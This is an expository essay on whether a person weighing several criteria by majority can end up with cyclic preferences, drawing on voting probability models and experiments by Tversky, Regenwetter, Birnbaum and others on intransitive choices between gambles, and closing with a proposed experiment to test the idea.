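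The Fourier weight at level 1 almost determines the probability of a cycle. O'Donnell's proof implies that this probability is at least 2/9 of the Fourier weight at all other levels. For criteria weighted 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, this minimum is 3.8%, very close to the exact figure. A rule that hardly ever produces cycles must therefore have nearly all its Fourier weight at level 1. O'Donnell cites a theorem by Ehud Friedgut, Kalai and Assaf Naor that any such rule almost always follows one particular criterion, or almost always contradicts it.

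*Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) describes a result that, when there are many criteria and none has much influence, weighting them equally makes majority cycles least likely. Cycles still occur 8.8% of the time among three options, and adjusting the weights can't lower that. *On The Probability of a Rational Outcome for Generalized Social Welfare* (Keller, 2009) proves that the probability of a cycle can't exceed 25% for any rule that favours neither option in advance and never penalises an option for gaining support. Weighted majority voting without ties meets both conditions.

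All these figures are for impartial culture. Keller extends Kalai's formula to cultures in which some rankings are more common than others, as long as each ranking is exactly as likely as its reverse. For example, suppose that ABC and CBA each have probability 1/4 and the other four rankings 1/8 each, so that B is in the middle half the time. The probability of a cycle then falls from 6.9% to 6.2% for five equal criteria, and from 3.9% to 3.3% for weights of 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1. These reductions are small because two criteria drawn independently from such a culture still agree on any pair of options only half the time. Criteria that tend to favour the same options make some rankings more common than their reverses, so Keller's formula does not apply to them.

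## Whether one learning history makes criteria agree

One person's criteria all come from the same life history, whereas different voters' rankings usually don't. If someone learned to want quiet, daylight and large rooms from the same good and bad experiences, those criteria may tend to favour the same flats. Such agreement usually makes cycles rarer among voters, and it might do the same among one person's criteria.

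### A shared value and a separate part

We can state the idea as a *common-factor model*, in which a criterion's score for an option is the sum of two parts:

score of option A on criterion i = s(A) + e(i, A).

The shared part, s(A), is a learned value that enters every criterion's score for A. The separate part, e(i, A), enters only criterion i's score and is independent across criteria. If the shared values account for a proportion r of the variance in scores, the scores on any two criteria correlate at r. When both parts are normally distributed, the expected Kendall's tau between two criteria is (2/π) arcsin(r), which is 0.33 for r = 0.5 and 0.59 for r = 0.8.

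For a particular set of options, the risk of a cycle depends on how far apart their shared values are. An exact formula exists if the separate parts have a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve. Let x, y and z be the exponentials of the shared values of A, B and C, measured in suitable units. A criterion then ranks A above B with probability x/(x + y), and it produces the complete ranking ABC with probability

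x/(x + y + z) × y/(y + z).

Either of the two possible cycles can arise in six ways among three criteria. The probabilities of the three rankings it needs have the same product for both cycles, so the overall probability of a cycle is

12x²y²z² / [(x + y + z)³ (x + y)(y + z)(x + z)].

If the shared values x, y and z are equal, the probability of a cycle is 12/216, or 1/18, the same as under impartial culture. If they are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, each criterion has a 2/3 chance of ranking A above B and the same chance of ranking B above C, and the probability of a cycle falls to 2.5%. With a ratio of 9 : 3 : 1, these chances rise to 3/4 and the probability of a cycle falls to 0.8%.

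### Where a shared value could come from

The simplest reason criteria agree is that attributes occur together. Newer buildings often have better insulation, thicker walls and a lift, so criteria for warmth, quiet and easy access will favour the same flats even if the person learned to care about each separately.

A single reward signal could add to this. If a good outcome strengthens everything the person noticed beforehand, then attributes that occurred together in good experiences all gain value. Somebody who was happy in a large, quiet flat would come to like both size and quiet. These two criteria will agree about future flats as long as size and quiet still go together, but they will disagree about a large flat over a nightclub.

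Experience can also attach a value to an option as a whole. A tenant who once had a bad landlord may think less of everything about that landlord's other flats, including the kitchens and the view. This effect comes closest to the model's s(A), because a single memory lowers the option's score on every criterion.

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner describe how experience might form motivations in *The shard theory of human values* (2022). In their account, past rewards build up "shards", which become active in situations like the ones that formed them and then influence decisions. A child who has enjoyed juice develops a juice shard that, when active, bids for plans that would lead to juice, much like the subagents in Sotala's model.

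Shard theory gives only limited support for a large shared part. All the shards come from one history, but each develops in its own contexts, and Pope and Turner expect that a plan will have to reconcile several conflicting shards. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compared the theory with psychological and neuroscientific accounts of learning and found that its emphasis on context resembles conditioning, but that it leaves out top-down influences that may make value learning less local. If general beliefs and goals shape many values at once, the shared part could be larger than shard theory alone suggests.

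### Evidence that judgements move together

A *halo effect* occurs when an overall impression of something influences judgements of its separate attributes. For example, an employer who likes a candidate's manner may also overrate the candidate's punctuality. *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option* (Bond, Carlson and colleagues, 2007) studied a similar effect in people judging one option on its own. The paper starts from the idea that people form an initial assessment and try to keep later judgements consistent with it.

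The effect also appears when people compare options. Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), in *The distortion of information during decisions*, gave people a prior preference for one alternative and found that they distorted new information in its favour. People with no initial preference did the same once they began to lean towards one. Both distortions were larger than the one that follows a choice, when people play up the option they have taken.

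The same researchers then gave people fairly ambiguous information about two hypothetical brands, one attribute at a time. In *Predecisional distortion of product information* (1998), they report that people judged each new attribute in favour of the brand already ahead, even when they did not have to choose. This distortion was roughly twice as large as the distortion that follows a choice.

*Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences in studies of risky choice* cites earlier studies that found average distortions of 0.43 and 1.37 points on a nine-point scale. The larger figure came from professional salespeople choosing between two hypothetical restaurants. A distortion of about a point could easily decide a close comparison but would rarely overturn a large difference.

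Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, measured several attributes of the same options before and after a choice. In their first experiment, 80 students rated the features of possible jobs before seeing any offers. After an unrelated task, they chose between two offers and rated the features again:

| | Splendor | Bonnie's Best |
|---|---|---|
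| Commute | 18 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Office | Private | Cubicle |
| Salary | $39,400 | $40,800 |
| Holiday | Minimal | Generous |

The researchers also placed one company in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial area. Splendor was chosen by 92% of students when it had the lively location, and Bonnie's Best by 72% when it did. The students' ratings of the other features shifted to support their choice, although the location had no logical bearing on how pleasant a cubicle or a long commute would be.

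In a second experiment, with another 80 students, both jobs had the same location. The researchers told the students to delay their decision because a takeover might eliminate one of the companies, and asked for ratings during the wait. Some of the shift had already happened by then, so it was not just a way of justifying a decision after making it. But for students who later chose Splendor, the changes in the desirability ratings were not statistically significant.

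The researchers used Cronbach's alpha to measure how closely students' final choices and their ratings on the four attributes moved together. Alpha is near 0 when the measures are uncorrelated and 1 when they agree perfectly.

| Experiment | Alpha before the offers | Alpha while waiting | Alpha after choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.22 | Not measured | 0.48 |
| 2 | -0.58 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

The increases are clear, but the final agreement was modest. With five measures of similar spread, an alpha of 0.48 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.16, and an alpha of 0.28 to about 0.07. These correlations are also measured across different students judging the same two jobs. A student who was unusually keen on Splendor's office tended to be unusually keen on its short commute. In the common-factor model, r instead measures how well one person's criteria agree across many options.

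### Why the shifts may not prevent cycles

The shifts in ratings changed the strength of the students' preferences, but there is no evidence that they reversed any. Students who chose the cubicle minded it less, but they didn't necessarily come to prefer it to a private office. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak point out that the attributes in their study clearly ranged from worse to better, which left little room for reversals.

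Splendor was better on commute and office, and Bonnie's Best was better on salary and holiday, so the two jobs were tied by simple majority before and after the shifts. Changes in strength matter if the person adds up strengths, and changes in importance matter if the person weights the criteria. In the first experiment, the importance ratings for commute, office and holiday shifted to support the choice, which could break the tie in a weighted vote.

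The changes also tend to fade. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, repeated the job choice with 28 students and asked for ratings again a week later. On a scale from -5 to 5, the average score favouring the chosen job was 0.41 beforehand, 0.95 at the time of the decision and 0.10 a week later. The importance of the dimensions on which the chosen job was worse fell from 5.7 to 4.57 on a scale from 0 to 8, and had recovered only to 4.75 a week later.

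A second experiment, with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, tested shorter delays. In three of the four groups of choosers, the desirability ratings returned to about their original level within 10 to 15 minutes. The ratings stayed shifted among students who chose Bonnie's Best, and the researchers had no clear explanation. The researchers also warned that shifts might last longer when a person meets unfamiliar attributes or keeps reconsidering the decision.

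Temporary agreement among criteria about one pair of options need not make a person's preferences consistent across several pairs. Suppose that someone slightly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and compares each pair on a different day. If the person's judgements of the attributes shift towards the leading option during each comparison and then shift back, all three preferences become firmer and the cycle remains. Someone who considers all three options together may avoid this, because a single favourite can influence every comparison.

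The favourite may also depend on which facts come first. *Choosing an Inferior Alternative* (Russo, Carlson and Meloy, 2006) found that the order of information could lead people to choose an inferior option. If a different attribute came first in each of three comparisons, a different option could come out ahead each time. Agreement that builds up during a decision could then contribute to a cycle.

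### How one history can train conflicting criteria

One person's criteria are shaped by the same reward system, but they can come from experiences that have little in common. A year in debt may teach somebody to avoid high rent, a long illness may teach them to value having relatives nearby, and a dull job in a small town may teach them to want a lively city. Each criterion reflects a real need, and a flat that meets one need may fail to meet another.

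A criterion that always agrees with the others is also less worth having. If quiet and floor space always ranked flats in the same order, a person could ignore quiet and still rank every flat correctly. Learning seems to avoid some of this duplication. In an effect called *blocking*, an animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone later presented with the light.

This argument rules out perfect agreement but allows a fair amount. Suppose three criteria each have a 75% chance of identifying which of two flats would make the person happier, and their errors are independent. Any two of them agree on 62.5% of pairs, a tau of 0.25, yet the majority is right 84% of the time. Criteria can therefore agree more often than not and still be worth keeping, because the majority can be right when one of them is wrong.

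Beliefs about the market can also make a buyer's judgements of different attributes diverge. *Jack of All Trades or Master of One* (2006) examines compensatory reasoning, in which a buyer who intuitively believes markets are efficient infers that a product's obvious strength must come with a weakness elsewhere. A diner reasoning this way may expect poor food when the price is low, whereas a halo effect would lead the same diner to expect a bargain. Which tendency is stronger probably depends on the product and on what the buyer already knows about it.

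### Choices without a dominated option

Even if criteria usually agree, they may disagree about the choices that a person has to think about. An option is *dominated* if another available option is better on every criterion, and people can usually discard dominated options quickly. The choices that take thought are mainly among the options that remain.

If three criteria rank a set of options strictly and no option is dominated, the criteria split two to one on every pair. Their average tau is then -1/3, the lowest value possible for three rankings, as it was for the three voters in Condorcet's example. This holds even if the criteria agree closely on other options. Sharing one learning history can make such sets less common, but it can't raise the average agreement within them.

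To find out how often these sets contain cycles, we can return to the 216 equally likely profiles for three criteria and three options. We already know that 12 of these are cyclic, and none of the 12 has a dominated option. Now suppose that the majority ranking is ABC and exactly one criterion dissents on each pair. Only three combinations of rankings are possible:

| Rankings of the three criteria | Ways to assign them |
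|---|---|
| ABC, ABC, CBA | 3 |
| ABC, ACB, BCA | 6 |
| ABC, BAC, CAB | 6 |

That makes 15 profiles for the majority ranking ABC, and therefore 90 for all six possible majority rankings. In each of these profiles, two criteria rank the options in opposite orders and cancel out, so the remaining criterion determines the majority ranking. Adding the 12 cycles gives 102 profiles without a dominated option. The probability of a cycle among them is

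12/102 = 2/17,

or 11.8%, compared with 5.6% over all profiles.

The right comparison depends on when people start to deliberate. A person may find a choice difficult even when one of the three options is dominated, if the other two are closely matched. If we exclude only the 24 profiles in which every criterion ranks the same option first, 192 remain and the probability of a cycle is 1/16, or 6.3%. The 11.8% figure applies when none of the three options is dominated.

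Agreement between criteria gives much less protection after this selection. The following figures come from the common-factor model with Gumbel-distributed separate parts:

| Ratio x : y : z | Expected tau | Cycles in all profiles | Profiles without a dominated option | Cycles among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 0 | 5.6% | 47% | 11.8% |
| 4 : 2 : 1 | 0.19 | 2.5% | 28% | 9.0% |
| 9 : 3 : 1 | 0.38 | 0.8% | 14% | 6.1% |

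The overall probability of a cycle falls by 85% between the top and bottom rows, but by only about half among profiles without a dominated option. Much of the overall reduction comes from profiles in which agreement makes some options dominated, and the second figure excludes those profiles.

Other kinds of agreement give different results. In the copying model, the probability of a cycle among profiles without a dominated option is 2/(17 + 18a). When a = 1, this is 5.7%, although the overall probability of a cycle is 0.9%. Two opposed camps never produce a cycle. In the near-cyclic culture where half of all rankings are ABC and the rest divide equally between BCA and CAB, every profile without a dominated option is a cycle.

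People can also select options whose shared values are almost equal. Suppose a flat-hunter looks at a hundred flats, finds most of them clearly good or clearly bad, and struggles to choose among three that seem about equally attractive overall. The shared values may account for most of the variation across the hundred flats, but they barely differ across the final three, so the separate parts determine the rankings of those three.

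The probability of a cycle then returns to about 5.6%, or 11.8% if none of the three flats is dominated. A high correlation across all the flats makes close sets less common but doesn't reduce the probability of a cycle within them. The criteria may therefore agree in most choices and still do almost nothing to prevent cycles in the difficult ones.

### How people deal with conflicting attributes

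These probabilities assume that people decide by counting criteria, but conflict between criteria may change how they decide. In *Correlation, conflict, and choice*, Bettman, Johnson and colleagues (1993) predicted that people would consider more of the relevant information and make more trade-offs when the criteria were more negatively correlated. People who compare the sizes of advantages on a common scale avoid cycles, so if the prediction is right, people rely least on counting when it is most likely to produce a cycle.

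However, Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) propose in *Reason-based choice* that people facing a conflict often seek and construct reasons to resolve it and to justify their choice to themselves and others. "It is better in two ways out of three" is such a reason, and relying on it amounts to taking a majority vote. Someone who finds it hard to compare minutes with square metres may prefer that reason to making a trade-off.

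Experiments on gambles provide some evidence that conflict makes choices less orderly. One gamble *stochastically dominates* another if it gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amounts. Suppose gamble X pays £12 on heads and £2 on tails. It stochastically dominates any gamble that pays £10 on one side of the coin and £1 on the other. X is better whichever way the coin lands if the other gamble pays its £10 on heads, but if the £10 is on tails, X is £11 better on heads and £8 worse on tails.

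*Conflict and the Stochastic-Dominance Principle of Decision Making* reports that people frequently chose the inferior gamble when payoffs were negatively correlated, as in the second case, and never did so when payoffs were positively correlated. People therefore didn't judge each gamble only by its own payoffs and probabilities. They made the kind of comparisons that can produce cycles, but the result concerns choices between two gambles, so it doesn't measure how often people form cycles.

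Conflict between attributes is probably common among things for sale. A landlord whose flat is worse than its neighbours in every respect has to lower the rent, which gives the flat an advantage on price. If most tenants want large, quiet flats, the rents of those flats will rise, so the rent criterion will tend to conflict with the criteria for size and quiet. Competition removes some dominated options and brings the overall appeal of the remaining ones closer together. This effect will be weaker when buyers have unusual tastes or sellers know little about competing products.

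A negative correlation between rent and all the other criteria need not lead to cycles, however, because it only splits the criteria into two opposed groups.

No study appears to have measured both how closely one person's criteria agree in their rankings and how often that person's choices form cycles. Researchers would need to ask each participant to rank the same options on each criterion, then choose between the options two at a time. They would also need to analyse sets with dominated options separately from sets without them, because a high average correlation across all the options would reveal little about the choices that people find difficult.

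## How often people's own choices form cycles

Someone who tosses a coin to choose between each pair of A, B and C will form a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. This is the benchmark for any reported rate of cycles in one person's choices. Researchers have argued about how to interpret such rates since early experiments by Kenneth May and, in 1969, by Amos Tversky.

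### Why a single cycle proves little

People with consistent preferences can produce cycles by making mistakes. Suppose somebody prefers A to B and B to C, but makes a mistake in 10% of choices. A mistake only in the choice between A and C produces one of the two possible cycles, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. Mistakes on both of the other pairs produce the opposite cycle, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9%, so the total chance of a cycle is 9%. In general, if the chance of a mistake is e on every pair, the chance of a cycle is e(1 - e).

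Preferences can also change between choices. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of an academic who meets a student three times a week and always picks the one of two places that is closer to where she has been teaching. Her ranking of the three places is ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. Over a term she chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. This is Condorcet's example with days of the week as the voters, and her preferences are not cyclic on any day.

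If a person ranks three options ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, and makes each of the three pairwise choices on a separate random day, she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 8/27, or 29.6%. Butler and Pogrebna give this as the highest probability of that cycle that changing but transitive preferences can produce. The opposite cycle has probability 1/27, so the total chance of a cycle is one third, compared with one quarter for somebody tossing coins.

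Asking for the same three choices twice helps to separate these cases:

| Person | Cycle in one round | Same cycle in both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking, 10% mistakes | 9% | 0.7% |
| Coin tosses | 25% | 3.1% |
| New ranking for every choice (ABC, BCA or CAB) | 33% | 8.9% |
| Fixed cyclic preference, 10% mistakes | 73% | 53% |

### Eighteen students and three sets of gambles

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober tested whether changing but transitive preferences could account for people's choices. In their model, a person can have a different ranking at every choice, and the rankings can have any probabilities, but preferences are never cyclic. The model also assumes that people never choose against their current ranking by mistake.

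The model still rules out some patterns of choice. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three links in a cycle, so the percentages of choices that agree with each link cannot add up to more than 200%. The academic's percentages add up to exactly 200%. A colleague who chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and C over A 30% of the time would reach 210%, which no mixture of rankings can produce. With five options there are twenty such conditions, and a person's choice percentages fit the model if and only if they meet all twenty.

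The researchers recruited 18 students without screening them for inconsistency. Tversky's best-known experiment had used eight people he selected from 18 because they seemed likely to make intransitive choices. Each student in the new study chose between gambles from three sets of five. One set updated Tversky's gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $28 to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. Another had cash gambles each worth $8.80 on average, and the third offered prizes such as about 40 film rentals or 40 coffees. The students faced every pair in each set 20 times, with other gambles in between to make earlier answers harder to remember.

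The model fitted 52 of the 54 sets of choices, and both exceptions came from the same student. At the 5% significance level the researchers used, we would expect two or three failures by chance even if the model were true for everybody. When they simulated choices from 1,000 sets of probabilities that broke the model's conditions, the test rejected the model in 77% of cases. The test would be less likely to detect somebody with only an occasional cyclic preference.

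The article also counts the cycles in each student's choices, which gives a rate to set against the benchmark. Five gambles contain ten sets of three, so 20 rounds of choices give 200 chances of a cycle per student:

| Gambles | Average share of cycles | Range among students |
|---|---|---|
| Updated version of Tversky's | 10.9% | 0% to 24% |
| Cash, all with the same average value | 11.5% | 0% to 27.5% |
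| Goods | 2.7% | 0% to 12% |

The student with a 27.5% rate cycled slightly more often than someone choosing by coin toss would, yet the model fitted these choices too. People who are close to indifferent choose each option about half the time, which produces many cycles without implying a cyclic preference. The experiment may have encouraged such cycles, because students had to choose a gamble even if they had no preference.

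### How mistakes complicate the test

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum challenged this approach in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), a comment on the study. His later paper, *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (2021), gives examples of how the test can reject transitivity when a person's preferences are transitive and accept it when they are not.

A person might always prefer A to B to C, but make mistakes on 10% of choices between neighbours and 30% of choices between A and C. They would then choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and C over A 30% of the time, the same percentages as the academic's colleague. This person breaks the model's conditions without having a cyclic preference. Another person might have one cyclic preference a third of the time, the reverse cycle another third, and the ranking ABC for the rest. They would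 pass the test despite having cyclic preferences two-thirds of the time, because the two cycles cancel out in the percentages.

Birnbaum instead asks each question twice in the same short session and treats a changed answer as a mistake. If the chance of a mistake is e, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 - e), so a person who changes 18% of answers has an error rate of 10%. Changes between sessions can then count as real changes of preference. The method uses complete patterns of answers, so opposite cycles do not cancel out. It assumes that people don't change their minds within a session and that their mistakes are independent.

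### Gambles designed to produce cycles

Butler and Pogrebna looked for cycles where they thought these were most likely. They gave 100 students eleven sets of three gambles and asked for every choice twice, with another task in between. One set had these equally likely prizes:

| Gamble | Prizes | Average prize |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

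When the gambles are independent, X pays more than Y two thirds of the time, Y pays more than Z two thirds of the time, and Z pays more than X five ninths of the time. A person who chooses between two gambles by counting the outcomes that favour each will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, a cycle like the one with the three dice.

The students' choices among these three formed a cycle 59% of the time in the first round and 60% in the second, and 26% of students produced the same cycle both times. Coin tosses or changing rankings would produce far lower figures. In a comparison set that Butler and Pogrebna did not design this way, choices formed a cycle 8% of the time in the first round and 4% in the second, and 1% of students repeated a cycle.

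Across all eleven sets, an average of 25% of students made choices that formed a cycle in the first round and 24% did in the second, about the same as for coin tosses. But an average of 11% repeated the same cycle in both rounds, compared with 3% for coin tosses, so the choices weren't simply random.

However, the most common pattern in the set above was Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z, the opposite of the cycle that counting outcomes would produce. It resembles *preference reversal*, in which people choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one but put a higher price on the large one. Here Y, the certain £10, acts like a price, because students who made this cycle treated Z as worth more than £10 and X as worth less, yet chose X over Z. Butler and Pogrebna had partly modelled their gambles on preference reversal and knew that it would make the other cycle less likely.

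Birnbaum reanalysed these choices with his own method in 2020 and estimated that 11% of the preference patterns were cycles in the direction of the likelier winner and about 18% were cycles in the opposite direction. He found statistically significant evidence of cyclic preferences in four of the eleven sets. Butler replied in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?* (2020) that the reanalysis generally supported the original findings.

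Because each student had answered only twice, the results could have come from a few people who always cycled or many who sometimes did. Birnbaum's 2021 paper reports an experiment in which 22 people faced each choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Seven of them showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least some of the time, and most of the others were consistent with transitivity. Fourteen of the 22 changed their preferences during the study.

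Some people have cyclic preferences that their mistakes can't explain, at least with gambles chosen to reveal such cycles. Counting the outcomes in favour of each gamble accounts for well under half of the cyclic preferences that Birnbaum estimated in the original data.

### What response times add

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use how long people take to decide as further evidence. People usually decide faster and make fewer mistakes when their preference is stronger. If someone chooses A more often than B, and tends to be slow when choosing B, the choices of B are probably mistakes.

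To turn this into a test, the researchers compare how often the person has chosen A and B by each possible deadline. If A has been chosen at least as often as B by every deadline, and more often by some, they conclude that the person really prefers A. They prove that this conclusion is correct for any pattern of mistakes, provided that stronger momentary preferences always lead to faster decisions and random influences average out to zero.

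Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to choices that other researchers had collected from two groups, of 60 and 30 people. One participant in the smaller group chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, and chose the chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%. But the participant also chose the chance of $450 over the chance of $400 in 60%. The response times supported all three preferences, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues classify this as a genuine cycle.

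Among the possible cycles in which response times revealed every preference, an average of 19% per participant were genuine cycles in the larger group and 14% in the smaller. Some of the possible cycles involved more than three gambles, so the 25% benchmark does not apply. These percentages are shares of possible cycles, not of people with cyclic preferences. According to a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, an earlier analysis of the smaller group had classified 18 of the 30 people as intransitive, but that analysis used a different index.

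Some of these cycles could be accidents of a small sample, even with the added information from response times, although Alós-Ferrer and colleagues regard their evidence as conclusive. The proof concerns a person's underlying probabilities, but the smaller group made only 20 choices per pair. The 60% in the example is 12 choices out of 20, and a fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time. The original researchers also collected both sets of data to study intransitivity, so the gambles were not typical of everyday choices.

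In the most common cycles in these data, people repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up a large part of that chance to get back to the biggest prize. The tenant who ignored rent differences of less than £50 formed a cycle in much the same way. But according to *Risky decision making* (2016), few people in newer studies chose the way rules of that exact kind predict.

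Cycles like these provide little evidence that people choose by a majority vote among their own criteria. The gambles differ only in the size of the prize and the chance of winning it, and in any pair, the gamble with the larger prize has the smaller chance. A simple majority vote between these two criteria would always be tied.

### Whether people count attributes

Experiments on how people combine attributes provide more direct evidence. In *The majority rule in individual decision making*, Zhang, Xiao and Hsee (2006) studied a rule of thumb by which people choose the option that is better on most cues, which could be attributes or advisers' opinions.

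They proposed that people would use this rule more when encouraged to compare the options one cue at a time, and less when encouraged to form an overall impression of each option. Two of their studies varied how people gave their answers and how the information was laid out, and the results supported this. For instance, a table that puts two flats side by side might encourage people to count each flat's advantages, while a separate description of each flat might not.

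If so, the usual experiments could make cycles more common, because they present options two at a time, which makes it easy to compare them cue by cue. People who look through a full list of flats may be more likely to judge each one as a whole.

In two further studies, Zhang and colleagues changed which option seemed better on most cues by splitting cues up or grouping them differently. In the earlier example, flat A beat flat B on rent and floor space but lost on the journey. If the person divides the journey into morning length, evening length and cost, and B is better on all three, B wins by three to two.

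People therefore seem to count attributes in some circumstances, but the set of attributes is not fixed. A researcher who predicts cycles from a list of criteria may be wrong if the person divides the choice into different attributes.

### Why rare cycles don't identify the cause

Experiments with specially designed gambles can show that cyclic preferences are possible, but a 60% rate of cycling among three carefully chosen gambles can't be used to estimate how often people cycle when they choose a flat or a meal. Researchers would need a representative sample of the options people actually face, and the result would still depend on whether they included easy choices or only those that people find difficult.

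A low rate of cycles among ordinary options would fit a person who decides by majority vote among criteria that mostly agree. It would fit equally well with a person who scores every option on a single scale and occasionally makes a mistake. The table below assumes a 10% chance of a mistake on each pair and preferences that stay the same between rounds. The correlated criteria come from the common-factor model with shared values in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1.

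| How the person decides | Real cyclic preferences | Cycles in one round | Same cycle in both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single scale of value | 0% | 9.0% | 0.7% |
| Majority of three correlated criteria | 2.5% | 10.6% | 2.0% |
| Majority of three independent criteria | 5.6% | 12.6% | 3.6% |

With one round of choices, a small difference in the error rate could hide the difference between the first two rows. If the person with a single scale made mistakes on one choice in eight instead of one in ten, their cycle rate would rise from 9.0% to 10.9%. The average cycle rate for the updated version of Tversky's gambles in the study by Regenwetter and colleagues was also 10.9%.

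Repeating the choices makes the difference clearer, but a repeated cycle still wouldn't show that a majority of criteria caused it. Stable cycles can also arise when people ignore small differences, or when they treat choices between gambles differently from comparisons with a guaranteed amount.

### An experiment that could test the committee model

A better test would predict each person's cycles in advance. Participants would list the criteria that matter to them for a familiar kind of choice, such as where to live, then rank about 20 options on each criterion separately. They would need to do this well before making any choices, so that a leaning towards one option did not distort the rankings.

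Twenty options contain 1,140 sets of three. Even if the criteria agreed well enough that only 2.5% of these sets formed majority cycles, the average participant would have about 28 predicted cycles. Some participants might have none, and the researchers would have to report how many had none.

For comparison, the researchers would choose other sets of three options in which the criteria also split two to one on every pair but the majority results form a ranking, as with the rankings ABC, ACB and BCA. Both kinds of set would have the same average agreement among criteria and no dominated options. The researchers would also need to match the sets for how close the options are in overall appeal, since people make more mistakes when options are nearly equal.

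Participants would then choose between the options two at a time, seeing each pair twice in one session and again in several later sessions. If they decide by simple majority and make mistakes in 10% of their choices, their choices should form a cycle 73% of the time in the sets predicted to produce cycles and 9% of the time in the others. If they use a single scale of value, the rate should be about 9% in both.

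Cycles can usually go in the direction the committee model predicts even when a single criterion decides every choice, so checking their direction isn't enough to test the model. Suppose the three criteria rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, and a person follows only the most important one. If they make a mistake in 10% of their choices, they will produce the majority cycle 8.1% of the time and the opposite cycle only 0.9% of the time. Asking the same questions again would reveal that these cycles come from mistakes, because the person would rarely make the same cycle twice.

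Researchers could also ask participants how important each criterion is and how large the differences between options seem, then compare the predictions of simple majority, weighted majority and adding up strengths. The comparison would be most useful for sets where simple majority predicts a cycle and the other methods predict a ranking. If people's choices in those sets consistently followed the ranking, their criteria would still conflict, but they would not be settling the conflict by simple majority.
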